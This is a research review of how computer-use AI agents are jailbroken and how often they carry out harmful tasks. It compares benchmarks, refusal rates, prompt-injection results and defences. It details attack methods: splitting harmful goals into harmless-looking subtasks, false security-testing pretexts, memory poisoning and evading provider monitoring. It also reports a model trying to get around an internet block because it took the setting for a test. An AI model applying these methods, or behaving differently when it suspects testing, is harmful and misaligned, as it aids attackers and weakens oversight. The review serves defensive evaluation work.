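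Human approval works only if the person sees what they are approving. The security firm Straiker describes an attack in which the approval screen left out the script the agent would run and the address where it would send the user's files. The agent's summary included both, but only after the files had left the machine. Trail of Bits also bypassed human approval of system commands on three agent platforms. These individual cases show how action checks can fail, but not how often. To measure that, researchers would need to run obfuscated requests on an agent with and without the check, as Zhang and colleagues did for input checks.

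## What can be done to an agent that cannot be done to a chatbot?

An attacker can lead an agent into harm through steps that each look ordinary, so that no single request gives the agent a reason to refuse. People also split harmful goals into harmless pieces when they use chatbots. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company's models consistently refused openly malicious requests from hackers, who mostly asked for innocuous-looking material and probably used it elsewhere. But a chatbot's user has to assemble the pieces and act on them, while an agent carries out each step itself, and its changes to files, accounts and settings remain in place for the next one.

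### Ordinary steps with a harmful total

One case in BrowserART is an attempt to break into somebody else's account by repeatedly guessing the password. Retrying a login after a typing error is normal, so Kumar and colleagues had their imitation website count the login attempts, and marked the behaviour as harmful if the agent made more than three. Each attempt looks legitimate on its own, so a safeguard that checks one action at a time would miss the attack.

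The researchers could use simple scripts of this kind for only 10 of the 53 behaviours that involve harmful actions. An agent could carry out the other 43 in many different ways, so a language model read the full list of the agent's actions and judged whether the agent had done the harm. In both cases, the evidence of harm is in the series of actions.

A BrowserART user still states the goal at the start, which gives the model one good opportunity to refuse, but a more careful user would never state that goal.

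### Splitting a task that the model would refuse

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured how much a user gains by splitting the task. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks, such as falsifying audit records, altering invoices and stealing data. The agents worked in a test environment with a real database, code repository, messaging system and file store.

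Each agent received every task twice, first whole and then split into about six subtasks. GPT-4o wrote the subtasks so that none contained both an action and the detail that made it harmful. The researchers cleared the conversation before each subtask, as if the user had opened a new account, so only the changes to the environment carried over. They counted a split task as refused if the agent declined any of its subtasks, and as completed only if every required change had taken place.

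| Model | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Completed, whole task | Completed, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

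Much of the remaining protection came from the models' mistakes. Of the 253 split tasks, Claude Opus 5 completed 108, refused 37 and failed another 108 without refusing. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the lower completion rates of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to "overthinking", though these two models also refused more often than the others. Protection that depends on mistakes will probably shrink as models improve.

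Splitting a task gives the attacker the skill of a model that would refuse the whole task. An open-weight model with its refusals removed may be easier to use but less capable. The researchers tried this with a small version of Llama 3.1, which refused nothing but completed none of the tasks.

The guard models did no better than the agents. Three of them labelled about 97% of the 1,522 subtasks harmless, and a researcher who labelled 150 by hand agreed with each guard at least 94% of the time. The guards were mostly right, because the subtasks are harmless on their own.

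Splitting a task gives the safeguards more chances to stop it. If they had an independent 20% chance of stopping each subtask, they would stop a six-subtask task 74% of the time. But Claude Opus 5's refusal rate of 14.6% per task works out to only about 2.6% per subtask, if each task had six. An attacker could also reword a subtask that the model declined and try again.

DecompBench probably shows splitting at its most effective, because the researchers designed its tasks to divide cleanly. When they tried 365 tasks from an older benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, in whole and split versions, splitting raised Claude Haiku 4.5's completion rate by much less, from 31.8% to 44.7%. They ran the larger models only once per task.

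*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of getting an agent to carry out a harmful task. In the persuasion attack, which resembles gradual escalation against chatbots, an attacking model tried over several messages to talk the agent into the whole task. In the splitting attack, it divided the task into ordinary tool calls and requested them one at a time. Splitting worked better against all six agents. It succeeded 73.3% of the time against Claude 4.5 Sonnet, compared with 27.2% for persuasion, and 94.6% against GPT-5.1, compared with 59.8%.

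The comparison somewhat favours splitting, since the attacker had up to 20 turns for it and only seven for persuasion. But unlike the agents in DecompBench, these agents kept the earlier conversation, so they could in principle have noticed where the requests were heading. They usually carried on anyway.

### AgentHazard

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, April 2026) applied the idea to agents that write code and run commands. The benchmark's 2,653 tasks combine ten kinds of harm, including data theft, destruction of files and unauthorised access, with ten strategies. Some strategies split the harmful goal into routine pieces. Others present it as debugging or a security audit, or hide it in files and encoded text. In a typical task, the agent has to repair or finish a piece of software and can succeed only by doing the harm.

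The tasks are shorter than the published statistics suggest. Feng and colleagues report that only 1,296 of the tasks, fewer than half, have four or more steps, so the median task has at most three. Their average "decomposition length" of 11.55 and median of 11.03 probably measure something other than steps, such as the length of the text.

The highest attack success rate in the main results was 82.9%, for GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, which served only as the agent framework for another company's model. The models tested came from the Qwen, Kimi and GLM families and were mostly open-weight, so the 82.9% is not evidence of how often a Claude model would refuse these tasks.

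Feng and colleagues conclude that attacks succeed consistently more often in the OpenClaw and IFlow frameworks than in Claude Code. Their results support this for IFlow but not for OpenClaw. The table shows the six models they tested in all three frameworks.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | IFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.4% | 24.1% | 80.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 24.6% | 71.1% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 57.8% | 64.1% | 74.7% |
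| Qwen3-VL 235B | 65.6% | 63.0% | 82.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78.3% | 50.0% | 84.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 82.9% | 70.8% | 89.0% |

Three of the six models did more harm in Claude Code than in OpenClaw. Kimi-K2 was far safer in Claude Code, while its successor, Kimi-K2.5, was far safer in OpenClaw. The two frameworks had similar average harm rates, 54.9% and 57.2%, while IFlow's was 83.5%. The choice of framework can change how safe a model is, but its effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another, even from the same developer. The 82.9% rate was not the highest in the table, and four of the six models exceeded it or came within half a point of it in IFlow.

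Smaller differences between frameworks may mean little, because a separate analysis in the same paper puts Qwen2.5-Coder at 43.0% instead of 57.8% in Claude Code, and at 64.2% instead of 74.7% in IFlow.

The judging adds further uncertainty. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each trajectory was harmful after one step, two steps and so on, and it was given the attacker's aim. In OpenClaw, it labeled 68.1% of Qwen2.5-Coder's trajectories harmful after three steps but only 64.1% after all of them. Harm done by the third step can't disappear later, so some of these judgments must be wrong. Gemini also labeled 33.5% of the same model's Claude Code trajectories harmful after a single step. Either many first steps were not as harmless as intended, or giving the judge the attacker's aim made it more likely to label them harmful.

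Feng and colleagues also tested four guard models on the task descriptions alone, without the agent's actions. Given only the first step, none flagged more than 4.1% of the tasks. Given all the steps together, Llama Guard 3 flagged 27.0% and three versions of Qwen3Guard flagged 15.3–16.6%. The largest Qwen3Guard has about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest but did no better, so size doesn't seem to be the problem. This result is more worrying than the one from DecompBench, where each guard judged only a harmless fragment, because these guards had the whole sequence and still missed at least 73% of the tasks.

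### When the instruction itself is harmless

OS-Blind, the benchmark of 300 desktop tasks by Ding and colleagues, is the extreme case, because the user's instruction is entirely harmless and there is no harmful request to split. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did harm in 73.0% of the tasks when it worked alone and in 92.7% when it worked in a multi-agent system with GPT-5 as the planner. Working alone, Claude Opus 4.5 did harm in 48.0%, and nearly all the open-weight agents did so in more than 90%.

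The Claude models did worse when the danger was already in front of them, such as a phishing page or a fake pop-up, than when it came from their own actions. For Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 82.4% and 62.4%, respectively. People would probably find the first kind of danger easier to spot.

An agent can refuse at any step of a task, but when Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 refused, it almost always did so at the first step, even when the researchers rewrote the instruction to be openly malicious. Refusals after the fifth step were extremely rare. A user who can make the first screen and the first instruction look innocent therefore avoids most refusals.

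Ding and colleagues read trajectories in which both Claude models did harm, and others in which Sonnet 4.5 did harm but Opus 4.5 refused. They found three reasons for the failures:

- Sometimes the agent never looked. In the code-injection tasks, both models trusted a project's instructions and ran its setup scripts without reading them.
- Sometimes the agent understood the material and helped anyway. Opus 4.5 identified a website as a gambling site, then wrote the requested guide for its users. It also read an abusive message and forwarded it.
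- Sometimes a disguise fooled the agent. Sonnet 4.5 tended to accept fake pop-ups as real, while Opus 4.5 often recognised them.

The second reason is the most relevant to jailbreaks. Ding and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training covers writing harmful text but not forwarding it. A chatbot can't forward anything, so training on conversations would rarely cover this.

Dividing the task made harm more likely, and not only because each model saw just a fragment. The researchers took 43 tasks that Sonnet 4.5 had refused when working alone but had never refused inside the multi-agent system. Of these, 12 ended in harm when Sonnet received the original instructions again, and 34 did when it received the planner's full list of subtasks. The number was 37 when Sonnet first worked out from the list what the user wanted and then followed a new instruction it had written itself.

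Sonnet could see all the steps in the second test, so missing information can't fully explain the increase. Sonnet may treat a list of specific steps as a procedure to follow. The result probably overstates the effect, though, because the lists came from runs in which Sonnet never refused.

The planning model also refused more when it had to describe more of the task at once. In a test of 80 tasks, it blocked 5 when each subtask covered at most two steps on the screen, and 15 when one subtask covered the whole task. The model operating the screen blocked 1 or 2 at every setting. The counts are small, but dividing a task into smaller subtasks seems to remove some protection.

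Nobody in OS-Blind is trying to misuse the agent, so it does not measure jailbreaks. But a hostile user could copy its setup by putting the harmful part of a task in a file or on a web page and then giving the agent a harmless instruction.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack that combined task splitting with a false pretext. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases.

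The group's software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the agents did not know the wider purpose. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping to test defences. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

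The sustained activity eventually exposed the attackers, and Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts as it identified them. Claude's mistakes also hindered the group. It sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. This fits the laboratory results, in which refusals stopped few of the split tasks and the agents' errors stopped many more.

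The case shows that the method works outside the laboratory, but not whether the splitting or the false pretext mattered more, because the group used both. The account comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude and could see only what the attackers did through it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that every type of attacker the company investigated, from state agencies to individuals, now works this way. In one espionage group, a lead agent divided the work among many others running in parallel. The group also saved its targets and standing instructions so that each session could pick up where the last had stopped. Anthropic found no hacking with its Claude Fable or Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against it. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

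People still chose the targets and reviewed the results. The report also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions. Splitting mainly gives the attacker speed and scale. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise the AI's work, and no longer in technical skill.

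An attacker can also hide an operation from the provider by splitting it up. Monitoring depends on linking requests, usually through the account that sent them. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages, in which case no single company can see the whole operation. DecompBench imitates this by clearing the conversation between subtasks.

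### Chat and agent jailbreaks compared

Agents also receive instructions through more channels than the user's messages, including web pages, emails, tool results and files left by earlier steps. Some agents keep a long-term memory, which can carry an attack from one session into another. In AgentLAB, Claude 4.5 Sonnet never carried out a harmful task that the attacker had planted in the material it was reading. But when the planted text had first entered the agent's memory as a false record of the user's preferences, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time. These were prompt injections, but a hostile user could presumably write false entries into their own agent's memory.

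An agent's action also takes effect at once, while a chatbot's reply does nothing until somebody uses it, although nobody can make a reader forget dangerous information. Kumar and colleagues built imitation websites partly because a post on a real social network could do public harm that they couldn't reverse. Changing a setting or deleting a file that has a backup is easier to undo. But the hacker with the stolen keys also tampered with one victim's backups, so restoring them would have brought the infection back.

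| | Chat jailbreak | Agent jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm | Harmful text in a reply | Harmful text, and also actions and their results, such as a sent email, a stolen file or a disabled firewall |
| Where the harm becomes visible | Usually in a single reply, or over several replies if the user escalates gradually | Often only in the whole series of actions or the final state of the computer, and sometimes only across several sessions or accounts |
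| How many chances there are to stop it | Few: when the request arrives and when the model replies | Many: before and after every action, but the models tested seldom refused after the first step |
| Which channels carry the request | The user's messages, including attached files and images | The same channels, plus web pages, emails, tool results, saved files, long-term memory and instructions from other agents |
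| Whether the result can be undone | The provider can withhold a reply before the user sees it, but can't take back what the user has read | It depends on the action: a changed setting is usually reversible, but a sent message or leaked data is not |

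## How often do current computer-use models carry out harmful tasks?

Recent Claude models refuse about four in five harmful computer-use tasks when a user states them plainly. Anthropic (2026) reported in October that, on a set of 112 such tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each refused 79.5% and Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 87.5%. Nine models that outside researchers tested in 2025 refused 23% of harmful computer tasks on average, though the tasks were different. Refusal rates also depend heavily on the test. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, refused 77.7% in Anthropic's February 2026 results and 58.9% in its October results.

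### AgentHarm, a benchmark from 2024

Andriushchenko and colleagues published AgentHarm in 2024 as an early collection of harmful tasks for agents rather than chatbots. It has 110 base tasks, which agents attempt using simulated tools. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o completed 48–55% of the harmful tasks when asked directly and 73% with a general-purpose jailbreak template.

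OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o several times since, so these figures are out of date. A test with simulated tools can record that a model asked for a harmful action, but not whether the action would have worked on a real computer.

### CUAHarm, which inspects the computer afterwards

Tian and colleagues built CUAHarm so that an agent's commands take effect on an isolated Linux machine. Half of its 104 tasks are harmful uses of the computer, such as stealing login keys, adding a hidden administrator account or wiping the system's logs. The other half are harmful requests of the kind chatbots receive, such as requests for fake news. Some tasks came from public reports of real attacks, and others from language-model drafts that people revised. Contributors rated tasks they had not written, and the researchers kept the highest-rated ones.

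Each run starts from the same saved state of the machine and lasts at most 15 steps, after which a script checks the result. The table covers the 52 computer tasks, which each model attempted once through a terminal and once through a graphical interface. Where a model's refusal and completion rates for an interface don't add up to 100%, it neither refused nor completed the remaining tasks.

| Model | Refused, terminal | Completed, terminal | Refused, graphical | Completed, graphical |
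|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 42.3% | 59.6% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 57.7% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.2% | 53.8% | 42.3% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.8% | 59.6% | 23.1% | 53.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 51.9% | 61.5% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.9% | 90.4% | 0% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 84.6% | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.9% | 80.8% | 0% | 13.5% |
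| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.6% | 65.4% | 23.1% | 17.3% |

On average, the models completed 65% of the tasks through the terminal and 28% through the graphical interface. Tian and colleagues write that the terminal agents also refused less, but the average refusal rates were nearly the same, at 23% for the terminal and 25% for the graphical interface. The graphical interface mostly reduced the models' ability to do the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 completed none of them through the graphical interface, even though it refused fewer than half. This may reflect a mismatch between the model and the test software, since its predecessor completed more than half.

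Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 88.5% of the tasks through the screen, nearly as many as through the terminal. UI-TARS 1.5, an agent built for graphical interfaces, refused only two of the 52 tasks and completed 42.3%.

The kind of request affected refusals even more than the interface did. The same nine models refused 86% of the ordinary harmful requests as chatbots and 72% as terminal agents. With the same tools and instructions, the agents refused only 23% of the computer tasks. Tian and colleagues emphasise the first drop, but the second is more than three times as large. One likely reason is that many of the computer tasks resemble system administration, so they look less suspicious than a request for fake news. Displaying the login keys stored on a machine, for example, is routine if the machine belongs to the user.

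Another weakness of the comparison with chatbots is that Tian and colleagues list public websites such as ChatGPT and claude.ai as the chatbots, and these may have safeguards that the agents lacked. Gemini 2.5 Pro also showed the opposite pattern, refusing 71% of the ordinary requests in chat and 83% as an agent.

The agents' instructions probably also made refusals less likely. They required the model to reply only with a command or a status code, and to try hard before declaring a task impossible, which left little room to decline. A company would be unlikely to write such instructions for a product, but anyone who runs their own agent framework can use them.

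With only 52 tasks, each run once, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Tian and colleagues conclude that newer models pose higher risks, but the increases through the terminal were small. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out 47 tasks there, against 44 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out 31, against 27 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The increases on the screen were much larger, at 48 points for Gemini and 37 for Claude. Gemini's increase on the screen came almost entirely from greater ability, because neither version refused more than one task.

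### OS-Harm, which covers everyday applications

*OS-Harm* complements CUAHarm with tasks in programs such as an email client, a code editor and a browser. Its 150 tasks cover deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection, and harmful mistakes by the model itself. The harms include harassment, copyright infringement, disinformation and data theft. All the models tested, including o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tended to comply directly with many of the misuse requests. They were also fairly vulnerable to fixed prompt injections, but only occasionally did something unsafe on their own.

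A language model judged whether each run was safe and whether the agent finished the task. The researchers compared its verdicts with people's using the F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision P is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that people agreed with, and recall R is the share of people's positive verdicts that the judge also reached:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The judge scored 0.79 on safety and 0.76 on task completion. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.79 would mean about one in five of its positive verdicts was wrong and it missed about one in five of the cases people identified. That is accurate enough to show that misuse was common in these models, but not to rank two models a few points apart.

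### Anthropic's refusal rates in 2026

Anthropic regularly publishes a refusal rate for harmful computer use. It gives a model graphical and command-line tools in an isolated environment and asks it to carry out 112 tasks in three areas: surveillance and unauthorised data collection, creating and spreading harmful content, and abuse at scale. Anthropic thinks a model should refuse tasks such as mass-playing content on a platform and posting invented customer reviews on several sites. For the Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 system cards, Anthropic gave each model every task twice, once with extended reasoning and once without, and published the average refusal rate.

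| Results published | Model | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.39% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.34% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.08% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.68% |
| With Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.75% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.29% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.82% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.70% |
| October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 87.5% |
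| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.6% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.5% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 79.5% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.9% |

For now, the refusal rates in the table can be compared only within one set of results, so they don't show that refusal has declined over time. Haiku 4.5 is the only model that appears twice, and its rate fell by 19 points between February and October. That is far more than chance would produce, so something in the test probably changed, such as the tasks, the instructions or the grading. Both descriptions mention 112 tasks in the same three areas, and Anthropic does not explain the drop in its October summary.

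Small differences within a set mean little. A rate near 85% on 224 attempts has a margin of error of about five points either way if the attempts are independent, and closer to seven if a model nearly always gives the same answer to a task both times. The smaller, cheaper Haiku 5.5 is therefore not clearly better than Opus 5.5. But it refused far more often than Haiku 4.5 on the same test, which is good evidence of progress in Anthropic's smallest models.

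Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.8 did worse than other recent models, and attributed this largely to the model starting tasks without examining their purpose. For example, it was more likely to treat a request to collect public data as a straightforward technical job. This resembles the blind goal-directedness that Shayegani and colleagues found in other agents.

Although Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on misuse in computer use, the same system card reports that it improved on two other measures of misuse. As a coding agent, it refused 95.1% of 61 harmful requests, up from 91.2%, and its susceptibility to misuse fell by a large margin in Anthropic's main automated audit.

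The results for models released between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.1 are less precise. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on safety tests for coding and computer use. If those tests included this one, Mythos 5's refusal rate was between about 82% and 94%. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in overall agent safety, mainly in resisting prompt injection. Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

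A refusal rate alone can't show whether a model is sensibly selective or just cautious. For coding agents, Anthropic tests 61 harmful requests alongside 61 sensitive but permitted ones. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the harmful requests and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones, so it wasn't refusing everything that mentioned security. Anthropic gives no matching permitted set for its 112 computer-use tasks, which matters because over-refusal was a problem for the first Operator.

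The rates also describe the models without the additional safeguards in Anthropic's products. Those safeguards may not help much with the computer-use tasks, which concern surveillance, harmful content and abuse at scale. The classifiers on Fable 5.2 block high-risk cybersecurity work and most biology research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

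Anthropic's figures also compare Claude models only with each other. OpenAI tested the 2025 versions of Operator on a different set of tasks, so the two companies' rates don't show whose agents refuse more. The closest thing to a common test of recent models is DecompBench, on which Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each refused more than 90% of the harmful tasks when the researchers stated them whole. These rates are higher than most of Anthropic's, possibly because Anthropic's set contains more tasks that could pass as legitimate work, such as the data-collection requests that Opus 4.8 accepted.

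### Refusing, attempting and completing

Of the CUAHarm tasks it did not refuse, GPT-5 completed 22 of 23 in the terminal but only 11 of 21 in the graphical interface. A refusal rate is therefore a fair guide to completed harm only when the agent is capable and familiar with the interface.

Prompt-injection tests can also understate how willing agents are to carry out harmful tasks, because agents may try and fail. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao et al., 2026) tested agents on 864 cases that combine websites with a desktop operating system. To separate willingness from navigation skill, the tests could start an agent directly at the planted instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's computer-use agent carried out the attacker's goal in 42.9% of cases, and Operator, the most secure agent tested, did so in 7.6%. Agents attempted the attacker's task in as many as 92.5% of cases but often lacked the ability to finish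 it. When agents had to find the planted instructions themselves, attacks still succeeded up to 50% of the time. The 92.5% and 50% figures are maximums that may come from different agents, so they can't be combined to calculate how often attempts succeed.

A developer can measure a model's ability separately from its willingness by removing most of its refusals. Anthropic tested versions of its models with reduced safety training on two simulated influence operations, one to discourage voters and one to inflame social divisions. The models used imitation social media tools, and Anthropic scored them against 70 criteria per operation. In the voter operation, Opus 4.8 met 73.3% of the criteria, compared with 57.1% for Opus 4.7 and 41.8% for Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.8 did better mostly because it was better at recovering from obstacles such as account suspensions. The ordinary versions refused both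 operations almost immediately.

This is reassuring about openly harmful campaigns, but it also means that refusal is doing more of the work than it used to.

### Scripts and model judges

For CUAHarm tasks that ask for information, the agent writes its answer to a text file, which a script checks. The script can confirm that the agent found login keys, for example, but not whether the user had a right to them, so checking the outcome doesn't always show whether it was harmful.

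A model judge can consider context, but it may misread a trajectory. Tian and colleagues tested four language models as monitors that read an agent's commands and reasoning and judged whether the task was malicious. On average, the monitors identified 77% of the malicious computer tasks. They identified more than 80% of ordinary harmful requests in every pairing of monitor and agent, and usually more than 90%. A single reply is easier to judge than a series of commands. Most monitors did worse when they saw only the commands. For example, copying a folder of pictures looks like a backup unless the reasoning shows that the agent plans to steal them.

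Judging a benchmark run is usually easier than monitoring, because the judge can be told what the harmful outcome would be. But that can bias the judge towards finding harm, as may have happened in AgentHazard. The safest design is probably to use both methods on a sample of the same runs and publish how often their results differ.

### One attempt or many

Anthropic's refusal rate is an average over two attempts at each task, and a user who keeps trying would get more tasks accepted than it suggests. Opus 4.8 did not refuse 18.3% of its 224 attempts. If it accepted the same tasks both times, a user who tried each task twice would get 18.3% of them through. If it never accepted the same task twice, the user would get 36.6% through. The true figure is between the two, and more attempts could only raise it.

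In Anthropic's prompt-injection results, the success rate depends heavily on whether the attacker gets one attempt or many. Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan, makes 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios. Against Claude Fable 5.1, two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, which Anthropic reports as a success rate of 0.07% per attempt. The two successes were in different scenarios, so over 200 attempts the attacker succeeded in two of the 14 scenarios, or 14.3%.

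The two measures can rank models differently. With extended reasoning, 7.14% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 12.0% against Sonnet 4.6. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 50.0% of scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 42.9% against Sonnet 4.6, a difference of one scenario.

These results also show that attempts are not independent. If each attempt on Opus 4.8 had the same 7.14% chance of success, 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once in every scenario, but half the scenarios resisted all 200. An attacker can exploit the weaker scenarios repeatedly, and one who can choose the scenario will choose a weak one. The average success rate does not show this variation.

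### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A score against a fixed set of attacks can become meaningless once developers have trained against similar attacks. Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning had a 0% attack success rate on an earlier version of the Shade computer-use test. Anthropic then obtained a stronger attacker, which succeeded against the same model on 28.0% of single attempts and in 78.6% of scenarios after 200 attempts, so the earlier 0% reflected the limits of the first attacker.

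Anthropic saw the same thing in browser use. Attacks on Opus 4.8 had a near-zero success rate on the existing automated test, so Anthropic hired professional attackers to find new injections in more complex web pages. When the model used extended reasoning without the additional safeguards, at least one attempt succeeded in 62.8% of 129 environments. The attackers had developed these injections against Opus 4.7, so the test may have missed weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

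Newer models resist such attacks much better, but results still vary by attacker. Against Haiku 5.5, fewer than one in 1,000 attempts succeeded on computer-use tasks when Shade had trained on earlier Claude models. On a separate benchmark, which Gray Swan created with British and American government institutes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 24.4% of graphical computer-use cases. Those attacks must have been more effective, because 15 independent attempts with a one-in-1,000 chance each would succeed only about 1.5% of the time. The same benchmark gave 4.0% for tool use and 0.2% for coding, so graphical computer use remained by far the weakest of the three settings.

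These are injection tests, and resistance to a third party's instructions doesn't guarantee resistance to a hostile user. But the lesson about fixed tests probably carries over. Anthropic reports how often its models refused 112 harmful tasks, and mentions no attacker who rewrites a request after a refusal. In BrowserART, human rewriting overcame 62% of the refusals. An agent that refuses 80–90% of plain requests could therefore do much worse against a determined user, as Llama 3.1 405B did in 2024. There is a hint of this in the system card for Opus 4.6, which reports both an 88.34% refusal rate and the pilot in which an adaptive auditor got the model to help with serious crimes on a desktop.

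### Whether the benchmarks agree

Li and colleagues catalogued 40 safety benchmarks for agents and ran twelve models on four of them. They then asked whether the benchmarks put the models in a similar order, using Kendall's W:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of benchmarks and n the number of models. S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank across the benchmarks and the average total. W is 1 if every benchmark ranks the models identically and 0 if every model has the same total rank. Li and colleagues found a W of 0.10, which is no evidence of agreement (p = 0.94). Four unrelated rankings would have an average W of about 0.25, so the benchmarks agreed slightly less than expected by chance.

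The four benchmarks aren't necessarily wrong, because they cover three different risks: direct misuse, prompt injection and the pursuit of a goal in ways that break its implied limits. A model could be good at refusing harmful requests from users and bad at ignoring planted instructions, as the separate results for Opus 4.8 on different kinds of misuse also suggest. A claim such as "the safest agent" is therefore meaningless unless it names the risk and the test. The finding would be more worrying for misuse if it held among benchmarks that all measure misuse, but Li and colleagues' figure can't establish that.

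Tests may also be too short to show how often models would refuse harmful tasks in real work, where a session can last all day. Most CUAHarm runs finished within 8–10 steps. Li and colleagues cite research in which refusal rates shifted by 30–70% once a model's input passed 100,000 tokens. They also describe how an agent that summarises its own history to save space can lose a safety instruction.

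### Models that notice the test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, as Anthropic found with Opus 4.6. Refusal rates measured in tests would then be too high. Opus 4.8 could very consistently identify records of real internal use as more realistic than Anthropic's tests, except for a narrow group of tests in isolated environments. When Anthropic altered Opus 4.8's internal state to make it less aware of being tested, its behaviour changed only moderately.

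A model could also be less careful if it believes nothing is at stake, as GPT-4o was when a prefix told it that it was in a sandbox. In less than 0.01% of the output that Anthropic monitored, Opus 4.8 tried to get around a block on its internet access during tests. In one case, it recognised that it was close to evading a restriction but carried on, partly because it took the setting to be a test environment.

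It is also unclear how much suspicion affects refusal on computer-use tasks. Haiku 4.5 voiced suspicion more often than most Claude models, yet it refused the fewest harmful tasks in both sets of results that include it. This is only one model, and it differs from the others in many ways besides awareness, but its results suggest that suspicion doesn't reliably lead to refusal.

Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also relies on external testing, reviews of internal transcripts and studies of the models' internal workings, but none of these measures how often a deployed agent refuses hostile users. To estimate that rate, a provider would have to find the harmful requests in its own traffic and count how many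 the agent carried out, and it would miss any that users had disguised well enough.

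## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

One of the largest safety gains measured on a computer-use agent came from 81 training examples in which an agent declines a task. A small open-weight model trained with them avoided harm in 66.3% of the tasks on OS-Blind, compared with 13.0% without them. Other defences have had smaller or less consistent effects. Safety wording in the system prompt helps some models a lot and others hardly at all. Rules enforced outside the model stop harmful actions but don't stop the model from attempting them. Most defences also reduce the useful work an agent does, and researchers have measured this loss less often than the safety benefit.

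### Training on agent trajectories

If safety training fails on agents because it consisted mostly of conversations, an obvious remedy is to train on agents at work. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, did this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that works from screenshots. They used three kinds of example:

- **Capability (2,199 examples).** The agent completes an ordinary desktop task.
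- **Risk handling (460).** The agent meets a hazard, avoids it and still finishes the task.
- **Refusal (81).** The agent declines, because the user's goal is harmful or because there is no safe way to finish.

For the risk-handling examples, the researchers took ordinary tasks and planted a hazard in each, such as a deceptive pop-up, an imitation website or a file containing malicious instructions. The user's goal and the test of success stayed the same. They formalise safe completion as follows, for a trajectory τ with T steps, where sₜ is the state of the computer at step t, aₜ is the agent's action and H is the set of forbidden events:

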